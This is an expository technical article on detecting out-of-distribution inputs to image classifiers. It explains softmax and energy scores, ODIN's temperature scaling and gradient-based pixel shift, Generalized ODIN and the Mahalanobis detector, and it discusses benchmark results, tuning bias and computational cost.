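# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by gradients and small perturbations

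## Unfamiliar inputs, detection scores and gradients

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained machine learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier with ten classes assigns one of the ten to any image, whatever the image shows. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. They worried about silent failures, such as a medical model giving a confident diagnosis for a case that it should pass to a doctor. Their paper coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*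 (2021).

A detector labels each input as familiar or unfamiliar, in addition to the classifier's answer. Post hoc detectors do this using a trained network, without retraining it. Many use only the network's output. Others also use derivatives, which measure how much the output would change if the pixels changed slightly, or how much the weights would change if training continued on that one input.

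### From pixels to a confidence

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose a network trained on it receives four images: a dog, an apple, a close-up of woven cloth, and random pixels. Only the dog belongs to one of the ten classes.

All four go through the same steps. The early layers turn the 3,072 pixel values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) into a shorter vector of activations, the features $h$. The last linear layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix and adds a constant for each class, $f = W^{\top}h + b$. The results are ten raw class outputs, the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

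$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ equals 1 during training, and larger values make the probabilities more equal. With three classes and logits of 10, 4 and 4, the top probability is 0.995 at $T=1$ and 0.335 at $T=1000$, barely above an even split.

The probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so the classifier must divide them among airplanes, dogs, trucks and the like even when the input is an apple, cloth or noise. The division is seldom even, because the exponential in the softmax grows so fast. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier gave its top class an average probability of 72% for photographs of scenes and 77% for Gaussian noise.

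### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

The dog is an in-distribution (ID) input, and the other three are out-of-distribution (OOD). The apple is near-OOD because it is an ordinary photograph of an object, closely resembling the training data, and only its class is new. The cloth is far-OOD because it plainly differs in both appearance and class, and the noise is an extreme case of far-OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, sorts the test data for CIFAR-10 in this way, with objects such as apples and bottles as near-OOD and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (2018) had earlier used a similar progression for a handwriting classifier, from letters it had never learned to shrunken photographs and then noise.

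A blurred photograph of a dog looks unlike the training photographs, but it still shows a dog, and a good classifier should recognise it as one. This is covariate shift, a change in how inputs look while their classes remain known. Zhang and colleagues count the blurred dog as ID. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) in effect do the same in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, where they aim to detect only inputs on which the model should make no prediction, not those to which it should generalise. In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, by contrast, Lee and AlRegib (2020) also try to detect corrupted images, including traffic signs seen through a dirty lens. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) likewise includes drifted samples of known classes among its OOD inputs.

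Both choices are valid. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) write in *OpenOOD* that the application has to define the distribution. An operator who wants a warning when the camera needs cleaning will call the dirty-lens image OOD, while one who wants the sign read regardless will not. Which classes count as OOD also depends on the application. A handwritten seven is far-OOD for the CIFAR-10 network but ID for a digit reader. We therefore can't tell whether the label "OOD" is right from the image and the gradient at that image alone.

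The boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD is also imprecise. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues could not sort the test sets by meaning, so they sorted them by how hard they were for detectors. Near-OOD is therefore harder on that benchmark partly because of how it was defined. Still, the difficulty is real. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) describes post hoc detection as mature on far-OOD but weak on near-OOD. The reason it gives is that far-OOD inputs mostly fail to activate the features typical of their predicted class, whereas near-OOD inputs activate them much as ID inputs do. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls near-OOD the most safety-relevant case.

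### Scores, thresholds and two baselines

A detection score is a number computed for each input. The detector accepts the input as familiar if the score reaches a threshold and flags it otherwise. The simplest score is the largest class probability, called the softmax score or maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats it as one.

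Two figures summarise how well a score works. Take these invented softmax scores for ten ID and ten OOD images:

| Images | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.72, 0.55 |
| OOD | 0.96, 0.88, 0.75, 0.70, 0.64, 0.60, 0.52, 0.45, 0.40, 0.31 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The ten ID and ten OOD images here form 100 pairs. The OOD image at 0.96 scores below three ID images, the one at 0.88 below six, and the one at 0.75 below eight. The next three each score below nine, and the last four below all ten. The ID image therefore scores higher in 84 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%, compared with 50% for random scores.

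FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only ten ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all ten. The threshold drops to 0.55, six OOD images pass, and FPR95 is 60%. If accepting nine were enough, the threshold could stay at 0.72 and only three would pass. So a single low-scoring ID image can double FPR95 while lowering AUROC only slightly.

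Not all papers define FPR95 the same way. Yang and colleagues treated ID as the positive class, which gives the definition above. The next version of their benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues, treats OOD as positive, so FPR95 becomes the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the same twenty scores, that would be 70%. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive.

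Neither figure reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 60% will raise about 495 false alarms and 40 correct alarms for every 10,000 inputs.

The other common baseline is the energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They define an energy that is low for familiar inputs, and use its negative as the score:

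$$-E(x) = T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

The softmax depends only on differences between logits, while the energy score also depends on their overall level. Logits of (10, 4, 4) and (7, 1, 1) give the same softmax score, 0.995, but energy scores of about 10.0 and 7.0. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

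In "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection", replacing the softmax score with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 network cut FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six OOD datasets. Average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on textures softmax had the higher AUROC (88.5% against 85.2%). The paper also argues that energy tracks the probability density of the inputs. This claim is less secure than the measurements, because adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its classification loss. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured a far-OOD AUROC of 89.5% for energy and 85.2% for softmax, but on near-OOD inputs both were at about 76%.

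### Input gradient, parameter gradient and Jacobian

Both baselines use the network's output at one point. Gradients describe how the output changes near that point, and backpropagation computes them by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers.

A model with two inputs, two classes and no hidden layers is small enough to check by hand. Its logits are $f_1 = 2x_1$ and $f_2 = x_2$, and its inputs are also its features. At point A, where $x=(1,1)$, the logits are 2 and 1 and the first class has probability 0.731. At point B, where $x=(2,1)$, the logits are 4 and 1 and that probability is 0.953, so the prediction is more confident at B.

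The *Jacobian* is the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all input components. For the logits, the Jacobian is the weight matrix, so it is the same at A and B. For the probabilities, its first row is $p_1p_2\,(2,-1)$ and its second row is the negative of the first. At A the first row is (0.393, −0.197), so raising $x_1$ by 0.1 should raise the first probability by about 0.039. The exact change is 0.037. At B the first row is only (0.090, −0.045), because the softmax is nearly saturated there.

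Researchers usually summarize the matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) shows that adding tiny random noise of variance $\epsilon$ to each input component changes the output by an expected squared amount of about $\epsilon\|J\|_F^2$. The norm is therefore an average over directions, and it can be small even where one particular direction is dangerous.

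An *input gradient* is the derivative of a single output or loss with respect to the input's components. The input gradient of the logarithm of the top probability is $(1-p_1)(2,-1)$, which is again smaller at B.

A *parameter gradient* is the derivative of a loss with respect to the network's weights. Lee and AlRegib interpret its size as how much the model would have to change to represent the input properly. Computing the loss requires a target, but the true label is unknown at test time, so the detector's designer has to choose one. With cross-entropy loss and a target $y$, the derivative for the weight from input $j$ to class $k$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,x_j$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. One obvious target is the predicted class, which is $y=(1,0)$ if there are two classes and the network predicts the first. Another is the uniform target $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which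 Huang and colleagues use in their detector, GradNorm.

| Quantity | A (confidence 0.731) | B (confidence 0.953) |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian of the probabilities, Frobenius norm | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Input gradient of the log top probability, sum of absolute values | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Parameter gradient, predicted class as target, sum of absolute values | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Parameter gradient, uniform target, sum of absolute values | 0.92 | 2.72 |

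The last two rows rank the points in opposite orders, even though the model and inputs are the same. A confident prediction is close to the predicted class and far from an even split across classes, so whether B counts as more or less sensitive depends on which of these is the target.

### The data manifold, and a disagreement about sign

In a linear model, all the variation comes from the softmax and the size of the input. A deep network is nonlinear even before the softmax, and most explanations of gradient-based detection rely on assumptions about where that nonlinearity occurs. Almost every point in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-sized images looks like static. Realistic images are assumed to lie on or near a thin region of that space, called the data manifold. The training loss constrains the network's outputs at points on the manifold but not away from it, so the network may well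 behave differently off the manifold.

Novak and colleagues tested this with networks that classified every training digit correctly. They measured the Jacobian norm along closed loops through input space. Some loops passed through three training images, while others went near no real data. The networks were much less sensitive close to the training images than elsewhere.

This suggests that noise and blended digits can be detected, but the apple may be harder to detect because it is a natural photograph and presumably lies on or near the same manifold as the dog. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a sister dataset of CIFAR-10, and showed it the other 20. With the softmax score, FPR95 was 84.1% and AUROC was 76.6%. The same network did even worse on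 uniform noise, despite the noise being far from the manifold, with an FPR95 of 100% and an AUROC of 64.3%.

Published results conflict on whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs have larger gradients. Lee and AlRegib, using targets that mark several classes at once or none, found larger parameter gradients for unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues found larger parameter gradients for familiar inputs when the target was uniform, and smaller ones when it was the predicted class, as in the table above. The different losses could explain these results, but the conflict over input gradients is harder to explain. Liang and colleagues, whose detector ODIN nudges each image to raise the confidence, measured larger input gradients of the log softmax score on familiar images than on most unfamiliar ones. They saw this at a temperature of 1000, and something similar at 1 when they compared images with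 equal softmax scores. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead nudge images to lower the confidence, and report that it falls further on unfamiliar inputs.

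## ODIN: raising the confidence before measuring it

Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks) in 2017 as an improvement on the softmax score that works with any trained classifier. ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature and, before scoring an image, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the network more confident in the class it already predicted. The idea is that this shift raises confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

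### The algorithm

For an image $x$ and a network with $N$ classes, ODIN works as follows.

1. Run the network and note the predicted class $\hat y$, the one with the largest logit.
2. Divide the logits by $T$ and compute the softmax probability of that class, $S_{\hat y}(x;T)$.
3. Backpropagate to get the gradient of the logarithm of this probability with respect to the pixels. Keep only the sign of each component, and move each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

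$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$$

4. Run the network again on $\tilde x$ and take its largest probability at the same temperature.
5. Accept the image as familiar if this score exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets so that 95% of ID images pass.

The third step reverses the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ to lower the probability of the true class and so cause a mistake. ODIN instead moves the pixels to raise the probability of the predicted class, so it doesn't need the true label. A typical $\varepsilon$ is 0.0014 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, about a third of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. ODIN uses the shifted copy only for detection, and the classifier's answer still comes from the original image.

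In the two-class linear model from the previous section, the shift raises the margin between the logits equally at every point, because the slope is the same everywhere. At point A, where $x=(1,1)$, the gradient has signs (+, −), so a shift of 0.1 leads to (1.1, 0.9) and the margin grows from 1 to 1.3. At point B, it grows from 3 to 3.3. The shift therefore doesn't help separate the two points at high temperature. It can help separate images only in a network whose logits rise more steeply around familiar images, which Liang and colleagues measured for most of their datasets.

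### Why a high temperature helps

At $T=1000$, a ten-class network gives every image a score barely above 0.1. Detection depends only on the order of the scores, which the temperature changes, so it doesn't matter that they are all close to 0.1.

A hypothetical network classifies images as dog, cat, car or truck. A photograph of a dog gets logits of (10, 9, 0, 0), because dogs look like cats but not like vehicles. An unfamiliar image gets (10, 4, 4, 4). At $T=1$, the dog's softmax score is 0.731 and the unfamiliar image's is 0.993, so the unfamiliar image wrongly ranks higher. At $T=1000$, the dog scores 0.25131 and the unfamiliar image 0.25113, which is the right order.

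Liang and colleagues explain this by expanding the softmax for large $T$. Write $m_i = f_{\hat y}-f_i$ for the margin of the top logit over the logit of class $i$. Two averages over the classes that the network did not predict then matter:

$$U_1 = \frac{\sum_{i\neq\hat y} m_i}{N-1}, \qquad U_2 = \frac{\sum_{i\neq\hat y} m_i^2}{N-1}$$

$U_1$ is the average margin of the top logit over the others, and $U_2$ is the average squared margin. Up to second order in $1/T$, the expansion gives

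$$S_{\hat y} \approx \frac{1}{N-\frac{N-1}{T}\left(U_1-\frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

The score thus rises with $U_1$ and falls with $U_2$. In the example, $U_1$ is 7 for the dog and 6 for the unfamiliar image, which helps the detector because the dog should score higher. However, $U_2$ is 67 for the dog and 36 for the unfamiliar image, so it lowers the dog's score more.

$U_2$ equals $U_1^2$ plus the variance of the margins. When two images have the same $U_1$, the one whose other logits are more spread out has the larger $U_2$. Liang and colleagues found that this was usually the ID image. They suggested that this happens because known classes resemble some of their neighbours and not others. The $U_2$ term therefore hurts detection, but its weight shrinks as $T$ grows. They proved that, without the pixel shift, the detection error approaches a constant as $T$ goes to infinity. In their experiments,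 raising $T$ above 100 brought little further gain.

Only $U_1$ remains at that limit, and it equals $N/(N-1)$ times the difference between the largest logit and the mean logit. At $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0$, ODIN therefore ranks images by how far the largest logit is above the mean. Unlike the energy score, this ranking does not depend on the overall level of the logits. Changing the temperature cannot help detect an unfamiliar image whose largest logit is far above all the others.

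### The original results

Liang and colleagues tested two convolutional architectures, DenseNet and Wide ResNet, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. Their OOD images were photographs from TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) and from LSUN and iSUN (both collections of scenes), as well as random noise. They cropped or shrank the photographs to match the size of CIFAR images.

In the best-known result, ODIN reduced FPR95 for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 from 34.7% with the softmax score to 4.3%, using cropped TinyImageNet as the out-of-distribution data. Wide ResNet gained less, although it was the more accurate classifier, with a test error of 3.7% against DenseNet's 4.8%. Its FPR95 on the same images fell from 38.9% to 23.4%, and its AUROC rose only from 92.9% to 94.2%.

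With DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 67.8% to 17.3% on cropped TinyImageNet images and from 82.2% to 44.3% on shrunken ones. With Wide ResNet, it still accepted 55.9% of the shrunken images. ODIN detected noise well, even where the softmax score had accepted nearly all of it. With Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 on Gaussian noise fell from 99.2% to 1.0%.

Temperature scaling and the pixel shift each improved detection on their own, given a suitable $\varepsilon$, and using both usually worked best. Too large an $\varepsilon$ made detection worse. For CIFAR-10, tuning on cropped LSUN selected $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0$, which is temperature scaling alone, and Liang and colleagues also applied that setting to their other datasets. The table compares it with a setting that includes the pixel shift, using FPR95 in percent for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

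| OOD images | DenseNet, softmax | DenseNet, $T=1000$ | DenseNet, $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.0014$ | Wide ResNet, softmax | Wide ResNet, $T=1000$ | Wide ResNet, $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.0011$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 38.9 | 27.1 | 24.5 |
| TinyImageNet, shrunken | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 | 45.6 | 32.9 | 25.5 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 | 35.0 | 21.8 | 31.3 |
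| LSUN, shrunken | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 | 35.0 | 25.6 | 18.0 |
| iSUN, shrunken | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 40.6 | 28.9 | 21.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from the temperature. Averaged over the five DenseNet rows, FPR95 falls from 37.1% to 10.5% with temperature alone, and to 7.3% with the gradient step added. The corresponding averages for Wide ResNet are 39.0%, 27.3% and 24.2%. The gradient step helps on shrunken photographs, where it halves DenseNet's remaining errors, but it worsens results on cropped LSUN for both networks.

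### Tuning on the images to be detected

The main weakness of these experiments is how Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$. For each OOD dataset they set aside 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.004, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95. They then tested on the dataset's remaining images. A deployed detector has no such sample, since nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

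Liang and colleagues replied that the choice of tuning set appears to be unimportant. They tuned on one dataset and tested on the others, and on DenseNet the results hardly changed. This is less surprising because six of the seven tuning sets had led to the same settings, $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.0014$. Tuning on the exception, cropped LSUN, raised FPR95 for shrunken TinyImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below the softmax score's 40.7%.

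The reply holds for those datasets, but they are not very varied. Five are sets of photographs from three collections, two of which are of scenes, and the other two are noise. The best $\varepsilon$ also changed with the training data. For DenseNet on CIFAR-100 it ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038, and when the OOD images were 20 held-out classes of CIFAR-100 itself, the tuned values were $T=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.0002$, which give almost the plain softmax score.

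Other papers found that ODIN depends more strongly on the tuning data. Techapanurak and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, tuned ODIN on one assumed OOD dataset at a time, and its performance on the other datasets varied with that choice. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, tuned it on adversarial examples made from the training classes, which requires no OOD images. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN's FPR95 on photographs of house numbers was 37.3% after tuning on such photographs and 87.8% after tuning on adversarial examples. The softmax score, which needs no tuning, had an FPR95 of 79.7%.

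*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposed a three-dataset scheme in which the outliers used for tuning differ from those used for testing. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reports that ODIN did well under this scheme, outperforming popular alternatives such as deep ensembles.

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. With standard settings and no OOD data, ODIN had a higher AUROC than the softmax score on 14 pairs. Tuning on OOD samples left that count at 14. When the classifier was trained on only a tenth of the data, tuning raised the count from 13 to 16. ODIN's advantage over the softmax score therefore doesn't come entirely from tuning. However, these counts don't measure the size of that advantage, and the dramatic figures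 from 2017 all come from tuned detectors.

Other detectors also have this problem. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that even the ranking of several newer detectors changes with the tuning set. To address this, they retrain copies of the classifier with a few classes left out, then tune the detectors using the omitted classes in place of OOD data. Detectors tuned this way mostly performed about as well as those tuned on the benchmark's own OOD images, though some did worse. On ImageNet, for example, one detector's far-OOD AUROC fell from 94.9% to 91.9%. They did not test the method on ODIN.

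### Generalized ODIN

Hsu and colleagues set out to remove the need for OOD data altogether. They fix $T$ at 1000 when using ordinary ODIN, and choose $\varepsilon$ from ID validation images alone:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{val}}} S(\tilde x)$$

This method picks the step size that gives in-distribution images the highest total score after perturbation. It searches only six values, from 0.0025 to 0.08, and suggests halving the result if it is too large. The method relies on Liang and colleagues' observation that perturbation raises in-distribution scores more than out-of-distribution scores. It doesn't check whether this is true for the network being used, and it can't turn the perturbation off where it does harm, because the six values don't include zero.

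ODIN lost much of its advantage under this rule. For DenseNet on CIFAR-10 with shrunken LSUN, its FPR95 was 40.8%, against 43.7% for the softmax score and 3.8% for the version that Lee and colleagues tuned on LSUN images. The comparison is rough because the networks came from separate training runs. The standard deviation across Hsu and colleagues' three runs was 18 points. With a residual network on CIFAR-10, ODIN had a lower AUROC than the softmax score on all six sets of photographs. On house numbers, its AUROC was 63.9%, against 87.7% for softmax. On CIFAR-100, though, ODIN beat the softmax score on every dataset with both architectures.

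The second part of Generalized ODIN replaces the fixed temperature with one that the network learns for each input. Hsu and colleagues start from the fact that a classifier's probabilities assume the input is ID. Writing $d_{\text{in}}$ for that assumption,

$$p(y\mid d_{\text{in}},x)=\frac{p(y,d_{\text{in}}\mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}}\mid x)}$$

Suppose an unfamiliar image has a probability of only 0.1 of being ID, and 0.09 of being both ID and a dog. The classifier reports the ratio, 0.9, and so looks confident. Hsu and colleagues build the same division into the network by computing each logit as

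$$f_i(x)=\frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)}$$

Here $g(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that an extra layer computes from the features, and it acts as a temperature that varies with the input. The numerator $h_i(x)$ measures how well the features match class $i$, using an inner product, a negative squared Euclidean distance or a cosine similarity. After ordinary training on ID data, the detector drops $g(x)$ and uses the largest $h_i(x)$ as its score. Generalized ODIN requires training a new classifier, so it is not a post hoc detector. On CIFAR-100, the cosine version lowered DenseNet's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.9%.

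The training loss contains no information about unfamiliar images, so nothing forces $g(x)$ to behave like the probability that an input is ID. For the cosine version of a residual network on CIFAR-100, using $g(x)$ alone as the score gave an AUROC below 50% on four of the six sets of photographs, while the numerator worked much better.

Hsu and colleagues also report results with and without the pixel shift. The table gives a residual network's AUROC, in percent, averaged over their eight OOD datasets.

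| Score | CIFAR-10, no shift | CIFAR-10, with shift | CIFAR-100, no shift | CIFAR-100, with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ from inner product | 97.0 | 98.6 | 72.3 | 83.3 |
| $h$ from Euclidean distance | 98.1 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 96.5 |
| $h$ from cosine similarity | 97.9 | 97.8 | 94.2 | 96.2 |

The ordinary softmax score averaged 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and 72.5% on CIFAR-100. Nearly all of the improvement in the cosine version, which Hsu and colleagues found the most robust, comes from the redesigned classifier. The shift added two points on CIFAR-100 and nothing on CIFAR-10. On house numbers, it lowered the AUROC of all three CIFAR-10 versions.

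Hsu and colleagues used the same ID validation images to choose $\varepsilon$ and to test the detector. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) criticises this practice as likely to overstate results. The effect is probably small here, since they chose $\varepsilon$ from six values without using any OOD data.

A harder test used DomainNet, a collection of larger images in several styles. Hsu and colleagues trained on photographs of 173 classes and treated photographs of the other 172 classes as OOD. The softmax score reached an AUROC of 75.1%, ODIN 69.9% and the cosine version of Generalized ODIN 69.8%. When sketches of the known classes were treated as OOD instead, the softmax score reached 75.5%, ODIN 80.7% and Generalized ODIN 84.5%. Compared with the softmax score, both versions of ODIN were better at detecting a new drawing style but worse at detecting new classes. Both differences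 are drawbacks for an operator who wants a sketched dog to be accepted as a dog.

### The same step in the Mahalanobis detector

The pixel shift can also be combined with scores that have nothing to do with the softmax. The detector that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. It computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and scores an image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which is a distance that counts more in directions where the training features vary little:

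$$M(x)=\max_c\,-\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Before computing the final score, the detector moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises $M(x)$, which brings the features closer to the nearest class. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with house numbers as OOD images, this step cut FPR95 from 45.5% to 7.7%. When the detector also combined scores from several layers, the step cut FPR95 from 8.6% to 3.6%. Lee and colleagues tuned $\varepsilon$ on images from each OOD dataset, so these figures have the same weakness as ODIN's.

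The step seems to work differently here. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) found that it moved the features of unfamiliar images (house numbers) further than those of familiar ones (CIFAR-10), the opposite of ODIN's account. A very small step therefore reduced the house numbers' distance to the known classes more than it reduced the CIFAR-10 images' distance. With larger steps, the house numbers overshot. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, their average distance was well above its starting value, while the average for CIFAR-10 images was still below its own starting value, and this gap improved detection. With some other networks and datasets, the familiar images moved further, as in ODIN's account, and the step did not improve detection.

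### The cost of the extra passes

The softmax score needs only the forward pass that classifies the image. ODIN adds a backward pass to the pixels and a second forward pass. If a backward pass that skips the weight gradients takes about as much computation as a forward pass, ODIN roughly triples the computation for each image. It also needs memory to store the first pass's activations, and access to the network's internals, so it can't run on a model that returns only its outputs. Temperature scaling alone needs only the logits from the first forward pass.

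The Mahalanobis detector needs more computation when it combines layers, because it computes a separate shift for each one. With $L$ layers it needs one initial forward pass, then up to $L$ backward and $L$ further forward passes, which makes up to eleven passes for five layers. Some of these passes can stop at the layer in question. Generalized ODIN needs as much computation as ODIN at test time if it includes the shift. Without the shift it needs only one forward pass, and on CIFAR-10 the cosine version detects out-of-distribution inputs no less accurately.

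## Why familiar inputs respond more strongly, and when they do not

ODIN's pixel shift helps only if it raises the scores of familiar images further than those of unfamiliar ones. Liang and colleagues account for this with a first-order expansion, which treats the log score as a straight line close to the image:

$$\log S_{\hat y}(\tilde x;T)\approx\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\rVert_1$$

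The L1 norm on the right is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. It appears because each pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, so the contributions add without cancelling. To this approximation, the log score rises by $\varepsilon$ times this norm, so it rises more for images with larger gradients.

The expansion follows from calculus, but the claim that familiar images have larger gradients comes from measurements by Liang and colleagues. Familiar images also tend to score higher before the shift, so a larger average gradient norm alone doesn't show that the shift adds anything. The more important evidence is that familiar images still tended to have larger norms than unfamiliar images with the same softmax score. Liang and colleagues plotted these results but didn't give numbers for the size of the difference, and every network in the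 plots was trained on CIFAR-10.

The expansion also leaves out terms that grow with the square of $\varepsilon$. Liang and colleagues suspect that these terms are why too large a shift makes detection worse. The terms depend on curvature, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar inputs, so some later detectors use it.

### Saturation at a temperature of 1

Writing out the gradient shows how strongly it depends on the temperature. In terms of the margins $m_j=f_{\hat y}-f_j$, the log score is $-\log\sum_j e^{-m_j/T}$, and its derivative is

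$$\nabla_x\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j\neq\hat y}p_j\,\big(\nabla_x f_{\hat y}-\nabla_x f_j\big)$$

Each bracket is the gradient of one margin, and its weight $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$ at temperature $T$. The weights sum to $1-p_{\hat y}$, where $p_{\hat y}$ is the confidence, so at $T=1$ a confident prediction has almost no gradient, even if its margins are steep.

Suppose a familiar image has logits of (8, 1, 0) and an unfamiliar one has (2, 1, 0). At $T=1$, the softmax probabilities of the two lower-scoring classes sum to about 0.001 for the familiar image and 0.33 for the unfamiliar one. If the top logit's margins over the other two were equally steep for both images, a small perturbation would change the unfamiliar image's log score about 270 times as much.

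At $T=1000$ the sums are 0.665 and 0.666, so this difference has gone. Every probability is now close to $1/N$, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\approx\frac{1}{T}\nabla_x D(x),\qquad D(x)=f_{\hat y}(x)-\bar f(x)$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean logit. $D$ is proportional to the average margin $U_1$, and it is what ODIN ranks images by at this temperature without the shift. With the shift, ODIN ranks them by roughly $D+\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x D\rVert_1$. In the example, $D$ is 5 for the familiar image and 1 for the unfamiliar one.

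### Whether a large margin has to be steep

For one kind of network, a large $D$ forces a large gradient. A ReLU network replaces negative activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If it has no biases (the constants that layers add to their weighted sums), doubling every pixel value doubles every logit. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) derives from this that each logit equals its input gradient multiplied by the input, $f(x)=\nabla_x f(x)^{\top}x$. The same holds for $D$, which is a difference of logits, so

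$$D(x)=\nabla_x D(x)^{\top}x\;\le\;\lVert\nabla_x D(x)\rVert_1\,\max_i|x_i|$$

When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the norm is at least $D$, so it is at least 5 for the familiar image in the example and at least 1 for the unfamiliar one.

The assumption about biases fails for the networks in ODIN's experiments, because their normalisation layers add learned constants. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) splits each logit of a ReLU network into a part that scales with the input and a remainder due to the biases. The remainder is constant within each linear region, so it can enlarge a margin without increasing its gradient. In the extreme case, a network that ignores the image and always gives one class a logit of 5 has a large $D$ and zero gradient. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural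 networks* (2025) proves that biases hardly change the gradient at inputs with a large enough norm, but only for networks with random weights.

Even without biases, the inequality explains little of what ODIN does. It gives a low minimum for familiar images and no maximum for unfamiliar ones. A norm of 5 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0014 would raise $D$ by only 0.007. At the same $\varepsilon$, raising $D$ by 1 would require a norm of about 700, or an average slope of 0.23 across the 3,072 pixel values.

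The argument itself also has a problem, because if the norm were exactly proportional to $D$, the shift would multiply every image's $D$ by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. The shift can improve on temperature scaling only if familiar images are steeper than unfamiliar ones with the same $D$. The only evidence that they are comes from the measurements at equal scores. This limit on what the shift can add may explain why temperature scaling alone brought most of ODIN's improvement.

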